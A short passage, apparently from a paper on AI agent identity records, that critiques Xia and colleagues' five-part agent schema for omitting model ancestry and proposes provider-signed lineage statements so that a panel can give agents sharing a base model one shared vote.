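Xia and colleagues represent an agent with five parts: an identifier, keys, declared capabilities, a reference to the underlying model and a level of autonomy. They note that the model reference "may be opaque", and they include no separate entry for ancestry. Two agents' records could therefore be complete without revealing that one company built both models from the same base.

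A more useful record would include a statement, signed by the provider, that names the base model and any models whose outputs were used for training. A panel could then apply the rule of one shared vote per base model. The signature would prevent the provider from later denying that it made the statement, but the statement could still be wrong, because a provider may leave out an ancestor or not know that its training data included another model's outputs.
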